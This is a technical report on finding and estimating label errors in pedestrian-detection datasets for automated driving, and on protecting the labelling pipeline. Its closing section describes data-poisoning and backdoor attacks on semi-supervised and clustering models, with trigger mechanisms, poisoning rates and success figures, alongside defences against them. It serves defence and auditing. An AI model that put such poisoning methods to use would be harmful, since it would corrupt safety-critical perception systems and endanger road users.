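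In tests on real label errors, the number found depended heavily on the second model. Penquitt and colleagues studied pedestrian labels in KITTI using two detectors, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, and three programs that score how likely each mismatch between a detection and a label is to be a label error. The reference labels came from repeated human annotation. Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall and clear to most annotators, the original labels had 330 missing or badly placed boxes. Even at the lowest confidence threshold, YOLOX found at most 186 of these and Cascade R-CNN at most 260. On looser criteria, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

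The scoring programs helped little because they mostly rank the boxes that the detectors propose. Only one combination of detector and program consistently did better than the detector alone. Reviewing only predictions with more than 95% confidence would have found very few errors.

Another approach avoids training on doubtful labels. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, used networks that had already learned from other images. Software cuts out each labelled box, computes its features, and compares its label with those of the ten most similar boxes. If eight of these are labelled "pedestrian" and two "cyclist", the label "cyclist" scores

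2/√(8² + 2²) = 0.24,

while "pedestrian" scores 0.97. The software flags labels with low scores.

On small photographs with inserted errors, this method worked well when 40% of the labels were wrong at random. When few labels were wrong, it raised many false alarms because it overestimated the number of errors. It also did worse when many similar items had the same wrong label, because the wrong labels made each other look right. In the running example, it could overlook a missed night pedestrian for the same reason that label propagation can mislabel one.

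Sieberichs and colleagues point out that a method inspecting only existing box labels can never find an object without a box. Of the 3,281 errors fixed in the corrected version of Pascal VOC that they used, 3,215 were objects with no box.

### Training a checker on inserted errors

A network can also learn directly what label errors look like, if it has examples. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, created the examples by damaging good labels:

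1. Take a dataset whose labels are mostly correct, and train an ordinary model on it.
2. Give each labelled object a 20% chance of an error. Choose at random between deleting its label, changing its class, and adding a label where there is no object.
3. Show a second network the image, the damaged labels, the ordinary model's predictions, and a map of where the labels and predictions differ. Train it to mark the damage.
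4. Run the second network on the original labels and have people review what it marks.

They tested the method on the street scenes of Cityscapes, first with inserted errors and then with 459 real ones.

| | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test | 3,106 | 459 |
| Errors found | 2,975 (96%) | 323 (70%) |
| False alarms | 4,423 | 4,568 |
| Share of flags that were right | 40% | 6.6% |

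A reviewer would have to check about 2.5 flags to find one inserted error and about 15 to find one real error. The number of false alarms hardly changed, so the difference arose mainly because real errors were rarer. Even if the checker had found 96% of the real errors, only about 9% of its flags would have been correct.

The 70% figure may be too high because the total of 459 real errors leaves out any that neither of two programs flagged. People found 228 of the errors by reviewing an older program's flags and another 231 by reviewing the new program's flags. If both programs missed another 300, the checker's share would be 323 out of 759, or 43%. The study states that it does not claim to have found every error.

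This checker seems to depend heavily on the ordinary model. When the second network was given the labels, the predictions and the map of differences but not the camera image, it found 96.3% of the inserted errors, slightly more than with the image. This suggests that it mainly learns which disagreements matter, and would have trouble finding an error that the ordinary model also makes.

Inserted errors also differ in kind from real ones. In Cityscapes, the objects given errors covered between 800 and 10,000 pixels, which excludes many of the small objects that people tend to overlook. The three types of error were equally likely, whereas the real errors that Penquitt and colleagues found by re-annotation were mostly missing boxes. Existing checkers that had performed well on artificial errors performed poorly on these real ones.

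### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can check whether a suspicious label is right. In Vasa and colleagues' AutoVDC system, a detector first predicts boxes for every image. Software flags predictions and labels that have no close match, as well as matching boxes with different classes. It then crops the image around each flagged box, draws the box on the crop, and prompts the vision-language model to check whether the box contains the stated object and fits it well enough.

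To test the system, Vasa and colleagues inserted errors into about 30% of the labels in part of KITTI. The table gives the share of flagged errors that each model correctly confirmed.

| Model | Misplaced box | Wrong class | Missing box | Box around nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 74% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1% | 57% | 99% | 80% |
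| Llama 3.2 | 14% | 38% | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 after further training | 90% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

DeepSeek-VL2 confirmed nearly all the missing boxes but almost none of the misplaced ones, perhaps because it checked whether the object was there but not how well the box fitted. A developer could not have seen this weakness from its 99% precision. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Vasa and colleagues expect newer ones to need less additional training.

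Llama was further trained on inserted errors and written explanations. The test errors came from the same procedure, so Llama's results may not carry over to real errors. AutoVDC flagged 71 of the original KITTI labels, of which 39 (55%) were wrong. Most of the 39 were boxes around completely hidden objects. These are real errors, but they are the opposite of a missed pedestrian, where a visible object has no label.

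A second test used nuImages, a larger driving dataset, and a detector trained on labels with 15% inserted errors. Only 19% of the detector's flags were correct, and filtering them through the retrained Llama raised this to 78%. The filter also discarded some real errors, so the share of all errors found fell from 86% to 77%. The inserted errors were random, which makes them easier to detect than consistent ones. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may learn consistent errors, in which case the system will not flag them.

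AutoVDC can also delete the labels it flags as wrong. In the KITTI test, it removed 696 of the 758 inserted errors, but also 46 correct labels. Vasa and colleagues say the correct labels it removes are often unusual or difficult cases, which a safety developer particularly needs to keep. They recommend having people check the flagged labels.

Qualcomm's data flywheel includes a similar check. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a pipeline built from the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects, and OpenCLIP, which matches images with text. They argue that automatic checks are necessary because labelling models make unpredictable errors that people are slow to find. They give no detection rate for the check, so their description is evidence that a company considers such a tool useful, but not that the tool finds enough errors for a safety case. They also mention automated tools and rule-based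 methods as ways to verify a dataset under ISO/PAS 8800, but do not specify what share of the errors a tool must find.

### Reviewing 8,000 flagged crops

Suppose a checker flags 8,000 of the 981,000 crops marked "no pedestrian", and the flagged crops include 800 of the 1,000 pedestrians that the labeller missed. The other 7,200 flags are false alarms, so one flag in ten is correct. At five seconds a crop, one reviewer needs about 11 hours to check the flagged crops, compared with about 1,360 hours for all 981,000.

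If the reviewer makes no mistakes, 200 pedestrians remain without a label, which is 1% of the total. A reviewer who recognises only 90% of the flagged pedestrians corrects 720 labels and leaves 280 wrong. Marking a pedestrian in 1% of the 7,200 empty crops flagged by mistake would add 72 new errors.

Five seconds may not be enough for difficult crops. In their KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people whether each box showed a pedestrian. This procedure, their quickest, took 38 seconds per box in total and introduced several hundred new errors. They concluded that low-quality corrections can add more errors than they remove. In a better procedure, which took 78 seconds per box, they asked separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and collected extra answers in doubtful cases. For 8,000 crops, the quicker procedure would take 84 hours of work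 and the better one 173 hours.

A vision-language model could reduce the work by filtering the flags before people review them. Suppose it rejects 90% of the false alarms and confirms 80% of the real errors, as GPT-4.1 did for missing boxes in KITTI. People then have 1,360 crops to review, which takes less than two hours at five seconds each. But the filter also discards 160 missed pedestrians, which raises the number left without a label from 200 to 360. In a safety application, saving nine hours of review is a poor reason to accept that increase.

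The remaining errors may also be concentrated in one condition. If all 1,000 misses were at night, the 200 that remain are 10% of the 2,000 night pedestrians. The earlier calculation for test labels gave a maximum of 61, so the labels would still be unfit for testing at night.

After an accurate review, the developer can claim that it corrected 800 labels and that 10% of the flags were right. But it can't claim from the review alone that the checker found 80% of the errors or that 200 remain, because it doesn't know that the labeller missed 1,000 pedestrians. If the labeller had missed 5,000 and the checker had found only 16% of them, the developer would still see 8,000 flags and 800 confirmed errors.

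A random audit of the 973,000 unflagged crops can put an upper bound on the number of remaining errors. If experts check 14,600 of them, they will find about three missed pedestrians on average. If they find three, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 520 pedestrians are still unlabelled. That is 2.6% of all pedestrians, down from an upper bound of 7.7% in the audit before the correction.

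### Measuring what a checker misses

Developers often report a checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right, because they learn it simply by reviewing the flags. Precision depends on how many errors the data contain as well as on the checker. If π is the share of labels that are wrong, R the share of wrong labels that the checker flags, and F the share of correct labels that it flags by mistake, then

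precision = πR/(πR + (1 − π)F).

In the example, π is about 0.1%, R is 80% and F is about 0.73%, which gives a precision of 10%. In a test where 30% of the labels are wrong, the same checker would have a precision of 98%. A supplier could therefore quote 98% for a checker that raises nine false alarms for every real error it finds in the developer's pool.

R, the checker's recall, matters more for safety and is harder to measure. The easy way to estimate it is to insert errors and count how many the checker flags. A developer could take crops that the labeller correctly marked "pedestrian" and change their labels to "no pedestrian". But the labeller recognised these pedestrians, so they are probably easier to spot than the ones it missed.

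Suppose the checker flags 95% of these inserted errors but only 80% of the real ones. After confirming 800 real errors, the developer would estimate the original total as 800/0.95 ≈ 842 and conclude that 42 remain, when the true number is 200. Inserted errors can still show that a checker is not good enough. If it cannot find pedestrians whose labels the developer deliberately removed, it is unlikely to find harder errors.

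A better test uses the labeller's real misses, provided the developer found them without the checker, for example through a random audit or with a thermal camera. The earlier audit of 15,000 crops would find about 15 misses. If the checker flagged 12 of those, its estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 96%. To show that the checker finds at least 90% of the misses at night, the developer would need 29 known night misses, and the checker would have to flag every one. The developer could also estimate recall from how much two checkers' flags overlap, but this requires an assumption about how their errors are related.

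The developer should build the checker without using the known misses. If the developer uses them to choose the checker's threshold or to train it further, the measured recall will be too high, and the developer will need a fresh set. The developer will also need a fresh set after changing the labeller, since the new version may miss different pedestrians.

Repeated retraining can make the labeller and the checker more alike. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes an annotation tool in which one set of models proposes labels and another model flags doubtful ones. After each round, the software updates all of them on the same accumulated data. This keeps the checker up to date with new images, but an error that it and any human reviewer miss becomes training data for both the labeller and the checker. For example, if the labeller misses people in dark clothing and the error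 is not caught, the next version of each model learns from images in which those people have no label.

A developer can reduce this risk by training the checker on human labels that the labeller never used, or by giving the checker a different sensor. For example, a laser-based checker may find a person in dark clothing whom a camera-based labeller missed. But dark fabric may also reflect less laser light, so the developer still has to test the checker on known misses of that kind.

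## Estimating label error without reference labels

Unlike audits and tests of checkers, some methods can estimate label error without reference labels. The developer runs several labellers on the same items and infers the accuracy of each from how often they agree. Software can count agreements over the whole pool with almost no effort. But these methods rely on an assumption about how the labellers' errors are related, and most measurements of real models contradict it.

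### Accuracy from agreement rates

Suppose three labellers mark every crop "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Labeller i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever class the crop belongs to, and an error by one labeller makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

Let dᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a labeller that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. Substituting pᵢ = (1 + dᵢ)/2 simplifies the equation to

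2aᵢⱼ − 1 = dᵢdⱼ.

If labellers 1 and 2 agree on 86% of the crops, 1 and 3 on 81.5%, and 2 and 3 on 78%, then

d₁d₂ = 0.72, d₁d₃ = 0.63 and d₂d₃ = 0.56.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, so d₁ = 0.9. It follows that d₂ = 0.8 and d₃ = 0.7. This gives accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85% without anyone inspecting a crop.

Two labellers would not be enough, because their agreement rate gives one equation with two unknown accuracies. Even with three, accuracies of 5%, 10% and 15% would produce the same agreement rates as 95%, 90% and 85%, so the developer has to assume that the labellers are right more often than wrong.

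The method fails if the labellers make the same errors. If three labellers are all wrong on the same 5% of the crops, they agree on every crop, so each product is 1 and the estimated accuracy of all three is 100%.

Even if only two of the three labellers share their errors, the accuracy estimates for all three are wrong. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 are 90% accurate and make identical mistakes, while labeller 3 is 85% accurate and makes independent ones. The agreement rates are 100%, 78% and 78%, which give estimated accuracies of 100% for labellers 1 and 2 and 78% for labeller 3. A developer who trusted these estimates might discard labeller 3, the only one that could reveal the others' mistakes.

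### The Dawid-Skene model

This calculation is the simplest case of a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 for working out patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) gives the model's key assumption as conditional independence, which means that among items of the same true class, knowing one labeller's answer doesn't help predict another's.

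According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), researchers call the version with a single accuracy for each labeller the "one-coin" model. The labeller in the running example needs the "two-coin" version, because it is right on every empty crop but on only 95% of the pedestrians. For more than two classes, each labeller has a confusion matrix, which lists how likely it is to give each label to items of each true class. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) presents the general model, in which the probability that M labellers give the labels k₁ to k_M is

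P(k₁, …, k_M) = Σ_y π_y × A₁(k₁ | y) × … × A_M(k_M | y),

where π_y is the share of items in class y and A_m(k | y) is the probability that labeller m gives label k to an item of class y.

Dawid and Skene estimated the unknown quantities with a repeated procedure, which a developer could run as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's true label.
2. Compare each labeller with these guesses to estimate its confusion matrix, and count the classes to estimate their shares.
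3. Use the matrices and shares to recalculate the probability of each class for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting items by these probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

The labellers can be people or models. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) applied the procedure to models that detect seizures in newborns. It notes that the procedure finds a local maximum, so a different first guess may give a different answer.

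The arithmetic is simple in the running example because the labeller never raises a false alarm. It finds 19,000 of the 20,000 pedestrians. Suppose a second labeller, also without false alarms, finds 18,000, and the first labeller found 17,100 of these, or 95%. If the two labellers' misses are independent, the first labeller's recall over all pedestrians is also 95%, so the pool must contain 19,000/0.95 = 20,000 pedestrians.

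Now suppose the second labeller misses the same 1,000 pedestrians as the first, plus another 1,000. It still finds 18,000, but the first labeller has found all of them. The first labeller's estimated recall is now 100%, and the estimated number of pedestrians falls to 19,000.

Partly shared misses give an intermediate result. If two labellers without false alarms both miss a fraction q of the pedestrians, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 if independent, 1 if identical), then

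estimated miss rate = q(1 − ρ).

With q = 5% and ρ = 0.6, the estimate is 2%.

Misses can be correlated even when nothing connects the labellers, because some pedestrians are harder to see. Suppose 10% of pedestrians appear at night, and each labeller misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 41% at night, with misses independent within each condition. Each labeller misses 5% overall, but the estimate from the whole pool is about 3.5%. Separate estimates for day and night would be correct, so a developer should apply the method to each condition separately. This doesn't help with conditions that nobody has recorded, such as dark clothing.

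Weak supervision uses the same model, with labelling rules in place of people. *Snorkel* (2017) describes a system for combining such rules. In a simplified setting with independent rules, equal accuracy on both classes and an average accuracy ᾱ above one half, it gives an upper bound on the error rate of the combined labels:

error ≤ e^(−2np²(ᾱ − ½)²),

where n is the number of rules and p is the probability that a rule labels a given item. With ten rules that are 80% accurate and each label half of the items, the bound is 64%, which is of no practical use. Bringing it down to 0.1% would take 154 such rules, all with independent errors. The real error may be far below the bound, but a developer would need other evidence to show it.

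### Two labellers and two populations

Hui and Walter solved a similar problem in diagnostic testing, where doctors and vets often have no perfect test to compare others with. Their method can work with only two tests if there are two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same accuracy in both, and the tests are conditionally independent. In a population where a fraction π has the disease, the probability that both tests are positive is

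Se₁Se₂π + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − π),

where Se, the sensitivity, is the share of diseased animals that test positive, and Sp, the specificity, is the share of healthy animals that test negative. Similar formulas cover the other three combinations of results.

The four proportions in each population sum to 1, so each population provides three independent figures. Two populations provide six, which is just enough for the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains that R tests need at least R/(2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) populations. Two tests therefore need two populations, and three tests need only one.

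A developer with two labellers could use recordings from a city centre and a motorway, where the shares of crops with pedestrians differ greatly. But each labeller's accuracy would probably differ between the two places, since a person on a motorway may be further away or standing beside a broken-down car. Accuracy is more likely to be the same in two similar city districts, but the shares of crops with pedestrians might hardly differ. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a schistosomiasis test, had planned to treat live animals and animals at slaughter as two populations. The disease turned out to be about equally common in both, so the study merged them and relied more on prior assumptions about the tests.

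Diagnostic researchers also use what they know about how tests work. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* adds terms to its model that allow the errors of two antibody tests to be related, because both tests measure the same biological process. The same precaution would be sensible for two labellers that use the same camera images.

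### Redundant sensors on vehicles

Automated vehicles often have several sensors that cover the same area, so engineers have tried to estimate sensor errors from the agreement between sensors. Much of this work comes from the Technical University of Munich and Audi. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) found in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that test drives could establish the reliability of a system that takes a majority vote of its sensors, provided the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) is one of the group's later papers on estimating error rates without a reference.

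An overview of the project, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), includes a model of dependent errors. In this model, the chance of an error varies from one situation to the next, and a bad situation raises it for every sensor. The number of sensors that are wrong at once follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters

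α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ,

where p is the average error rate of a sensor and ρ is the correlation between two sensors' errors.

Suppose three sensors each miss 1% of objects, and the vehicle accepts an object when at least two detect it. If the sensors' errors are independent, the vehicle misses 0.03% of objects. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors, the model gives 0.29%, almost ten times as many. Berk and colleagues used the model to set requirements for individual sensors. They describe measuring the dependence between different sensor technologies as an unsolved problem.

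Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth*, used real recordings instead of the simulated data of an earlier test. They selected an area that five sensors all covered and compared the estimates with a reference based on high-resolution laser data and human labels. The estimates were of the same order of magnitude as the true values but did not match them exactly. That may be accurate enough to compare sensors, but a sensor with an estimated miss rate of 2% could actually miss 5% of objects.

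Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) later used Waymo data in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*. They converted each sensor's list of objects into yes-or-no answers about whether an area contained an object. Their estimates were close, but the results were sensitive to the method's settings. This is a serious weakness for a safety case, because a developer without reference labels cannot tell which settings are right.

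Engineers could also use the vote as the reference. If most sensors detect a road user and one does not, software counts a miss for that sensor. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) say this option has perhaps the best potential for very large amounts of driving. However, they found no published implementation on real vehicle data. They also warn that rare errors in an automatic reference, which hardly matter in a small trial, become likely at the scale that safety testing needs.

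### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest measurements of correlated errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. After adjusting for accuracy, models from different companies agreed only about 2 percentage points less often than models from the same company. More accurate models had more similar errors. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

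*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

These percentages don't apply directly to pedestrian labels, because with only two classes, labellers that are both wrong about a crop always give it the same label. The developer needs to know how often this happens.

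Two other results come closer to this. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Mistakes in the human ratings used as the reference may explain some of this, since each one makes every model appear wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Events nobody could have foreseen probably account for part of the 0.77.

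For vision, the most relevant evidence is older and comes from small networks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs and measured the correlation between the networks' errors.

| Difference between the two networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately, but with the same data and design | 0.71 | 0.73 |
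| Different architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Different images, architecture and method of setting starting values | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the architecture made no difference, and changing the training images helped only a little. In a related test with five networks, each about 91% accurate on the letters, at least three were right on 92% of the images. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 99.4%.

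Gottschalk and colleagues divided the images into eight groups by the networks' combined certainty. The correlation was highest in the most certain group, at 0.99 or 1.0 in every comparison, and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain. The networks probably make few errors in the most certain group, so those figures may be based on only a few images. Still, this is a concern for automatic labelling, because a confidence threshold accepts the labels whose errors the networks are most likely to share.

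### Ways to make errors more independent

Different inputs reduced the correlation more than different training data did. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, the average correlation was about 0.24. The networks were less accurate, at 70% to 82%. The views were also only a stand-in for different sensors. A camera and a laser scanner differ more than two viewing angles do, but fog or a parked van can still hide a person from both.

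Training networks to avoid each other's mistakes was less successful. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty for shared errors, which brought the correlation between two networks below 0.3 but reduced their average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. A milder penalty left a correlation of about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost 1 percentage point.

Whether two automatic labellers make independent errors also depends on who or what labelled their training data. Labellers with different architectures and training images may both miss distant people if their annotators were told to ignore them. A developer who wants independent errors should therefore use different sources of training labels as well as different images. The evidence on language models suggests that just buying a second model from another company will do much less to make the errors independent.

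### Testing whether errors are independent

With three labellers, agreement alone cannot reveal shared errors, because the one-coin model has three unknown accuracies to fit three agreement rates. A fourth labeller makes a check possible. If the model is correct, then

(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₃₄ − 1) = (2a₁₃ − 1)(2a₂₄ − 1) = (2a₁₄ − 1)(2a₂₃ − 1),

because each product equals d₁d₂d₃d₄. A clear difference between the products, beyond sampling error, shows that some assumption is false. Equal products prove little, since four labellers that make identical errors would also pass, with every product equal to 1.

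More elaborate checks also work poorly. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 sets of results from four diagnostic tests. Tests 1 and 2 made related errors on people with the disease, and tests 3 and 4 were independent. The study then fitted a model that wrongly assumed all four were independent.

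The best of three common checks detected a problem in 74% of the datasets, but it identified the pair responsible, tests 1 and 2, in only 12%. In 65%, it wrongly identified tests 3 and 4. This happens because the model's estimates shift to fit the unusually high agreement between tests 1 and 2, and then no longer fit the other pair. In one setting, tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people and the model predicted 86%, while tests 3 and 4 agreed on 82% and the model predicted only 79%.

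The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by about 9 percentage points. More data narrowed the 95% intervals around these wrong estimates. With 5,000 people in each dataset, the intervals for these two sensitivities contained the true value only about 5% of the time.

Reference labels allow a direct test of independence, but this test needs almost as many of them as directly testing how often both labellers miss the same pedestrian. Suppose two labellers each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 0.01%. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, it takes about 27,000 pedestrians with reference labels to show that the correlation is low enough for this figure to be roughly right, which is more than the whole pool contains. Testing directly that no more than 0.01% of pedestrians are missed by both labellers would take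 about 30,000.

### Checks that do not assume independence

Disagreement alone sets a lower bound on the labellers' combined error. When two labellers give a crop different labels, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate. In the first example, labellers 2 and 3 disagree on 22% of the crops, so at least one of them is wrong on 11% or more, and they cannot both be 90% accurate.

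Three labellers can give a stronger result. With two classes, each crop on which they disagree adds to exactly two of the three pairwise disagreement rates. They therefore disagree on (14% + 18.5% + 22%)/2 = 27.25% of the crops. At least one labeller is wrong on each of these crops, so the three error rates must add up to at least 27.25%. The true total in the example is 30%.

The same reasoning applies to missed pedestrians. Suppose a thermal-camera labeller marks "pedestrian" on 3,000 crops that the main labeller marked "no pedestrian". Each is either a miss by the main labeller or a false alarm by the thermal one. If the developer claims at most 200 misses for the main labeller and at most 500 false alarms for the thermal one, at least one claim must be wrong. Experts can review the 3,000 crops to find out which.

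These checks can only rule out good accuracy, never establish it. Labellers that are all wrong in the same way never disagree.

### Use in a safety case

Disagreement checks are the easiest of these methods to defend, because they assume nothing about how errors are related and cover every item in the pool. A developer can use them to reject a labeller before paying for an audit, and an assessor can use them to challenge a supplier's accuracy figures. Both should treat a pass as only weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

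An accuracy estimate from Dawid-Skene, Hui-Walter or a weak-supervision model needs a separate argument that the labellers' errors are independent in each condition. Using different sensors and different sources of training labels can support that argument, and a HAZOP can help find causes, such as fog, that would affect several labellers at once. The developer should also show how much the estimate changes under plausible correlations between errors, because a single estimate that assumes independence will usually be too high.

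If the developer has a random sample with reference labels, they can measure the error rate directly, and the agreement model adds little for that pool, though it may be more useful for later pools. Suppose the sample shows that two labellers' misses have a correlation of 0.6, and their agreement in the next pool suggests a miss rate of 1%. Dividing by 1 − 0.6 gives a corrected estimate of 2.5%. But if the correlation has risen to 0.8 in the new data, the true rate is 5%. The developer can therefore use the corrected estimate to help decide which pools to audit first, but not as a substitute for auditing them.

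*Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* reports that the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends models of this kind for validating diagnostic tests. The paper also cautions that the estimates depend on the chosen model. For vehicles, the nearest equivalent to that recommendation in the guidance discussed earlier is that AMLAS accepts diverse data sources as evidence of accuracy.

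## Controlling the pipeline against tampering, tool faults and change

Every check described so far applies to one set of labels at one time. Afterwards, an attacker may change the data, a software fault may attach labels to the wrong images, or the developer may replace the labeller. A safety case must therefore show that the component learned from the labels that passed the checks, and that those checks still apply.

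### Tampering with unlabelled data

Developers rarely inspect unlabelled data closely, because they use it to avoid that work. Much of it also comes from sources that anyone can add to. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. A carmaker that uses only its own vehicles' recordings is less exposed to tampering, but the general-purpose models it uses to label them may have been trained on web images.

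Carlini tested whether an attacker could make a model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label by altering only unlabelled data. The altered images exploited the way semi-supervised methods pass labels between similar images. The attack succeeded in 67% of attempts when these images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. Comparable attacks on fully labelled data had needed to alter about 1% of it. The models kept their normal accuracy, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

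These averages cover three semi-supervised methods and three collections of photographs and house numbers, with only eight attempts in each setting. More accurate methods were easier to attack, perhaps because they learn more from the unlabelled data. More human labels helped in some cases. When the number of labels rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks on one method fell from five in eight to one in eight, but attacks on FixMatch still succeeded seven times in eight.

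Carlini also tested two defences. The first groups similar images and removes the largest group. It stopped his attack, but an attacker could evade it by shifting or recolouring the images. The second tracks how the model's predictions change during training and removes images whose predictions follow those of only a few others. It found all the altered images in his tests, but it requires training the model twice, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it. The ordinary images it came closest to removing were near-duplicates. Road recordings contain many near-duplicates because consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so this defence might remove many harmless crops.

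A backdoor attack makes a model give the answer the attacker chose for inputs that contain a certain pattern, called a trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cites an attack that altered 0.2% of the data, all of it unlabelled, and succeeded 97% of the time.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, reduced the average success rate of several such attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%. Their defence blurs the images slightly, trains the model on which classes an image does not belong to, and mixes unlabelled images with trusted labelled ones. They report no loss of accuracy on clean images. The blurring works because the successful triggers they examined resemble fine noise, and an attacker who knew this could look for another kind. Their theorem concerns how well the model learns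 its task, so it does not guarantee resistance to attack. Blurring may also hide distant pedestrians only a few pixels wide, so a developer should measure recall on small pedestrians before using this defence.

Unsupervised labelling is also vulnerable to tampering. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) altered a small share of the unlabelled photographs used to train a clustering model. The model still grouped clean images well, but it put images containing the attack's trigger into the wrong clusters. The size of the effect varied between datasets. As a defence, they trained a new model from the tampered one, using a small set of clean images. This restored much of the clustering ability but did not fully remove the backdoor.

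### Which attacks an audit can find

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classifies backdoor attacks by whether they change labels or leave every label correct. An audit of label accuracy can find only the attacks that change labels.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied an attack that changes only labels, as a dishonest annotator or a compromised labeller could. With 3% of the labels changed in a set of 50,000 small photographs, the trained model gave the attacker's answer for 99.7% of the images of one class that carried the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points. But 3% is a large share by the standards of a safety audit. In the running example it would be 30,000 labels, and a random sample of 15,000 crops would include about 450 of the changed labels.

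An attack that leaves the labels correct would produce no errors in that sample. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), the attacker alters newly collected images before they enter the pool, and people then label them correctly. A component trained on a pool with no label errors can therefore still contain a backdoor. The paper argues that new data are an easier target than the original training set, because altering the original set usually requires inside access. A developer who keeps adding recordings gives an attacker repeated opportunities.

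Dey and Islam's results give another reason not to search for changed labels with a model trained on those labels. They compared each image's label with those of similar images, using features from different networks. They then measured the chance that this check ranked a changed label as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test, the figure was 0.55 with features from a network trained on the tampered labels and 0.97 with features from a public network not trained on them.

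However, a good detection score did not always mean a safe model. Confident learning, the error-detection method mentioned earlier, ranked the changed labels better than Dey and Islam's check in two of four tests, yet in one test the trigger worked on the retrained model 2.6 times as often as it did after their check. Their check removed the backdoor completely in one test, but about a quarter of the attack's effect remained in the other three. They also found that an attacker who knows the check can get around it. A developer should therefore retrain the component after removing suspicious labels and test it again on trusted data. This test can include known kinds of trigger, but it cannot rule out an unknown one.

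### What provenance and integrity checks prevent

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel or label changes the code. A developer can store the hashes of all images and labels at the time of an audit, then recalculate them just before training. If they match, the component will learn from the files that the experts checked. This protects against changes to the labels after the audit and against mistakes such as training on last month's labels.

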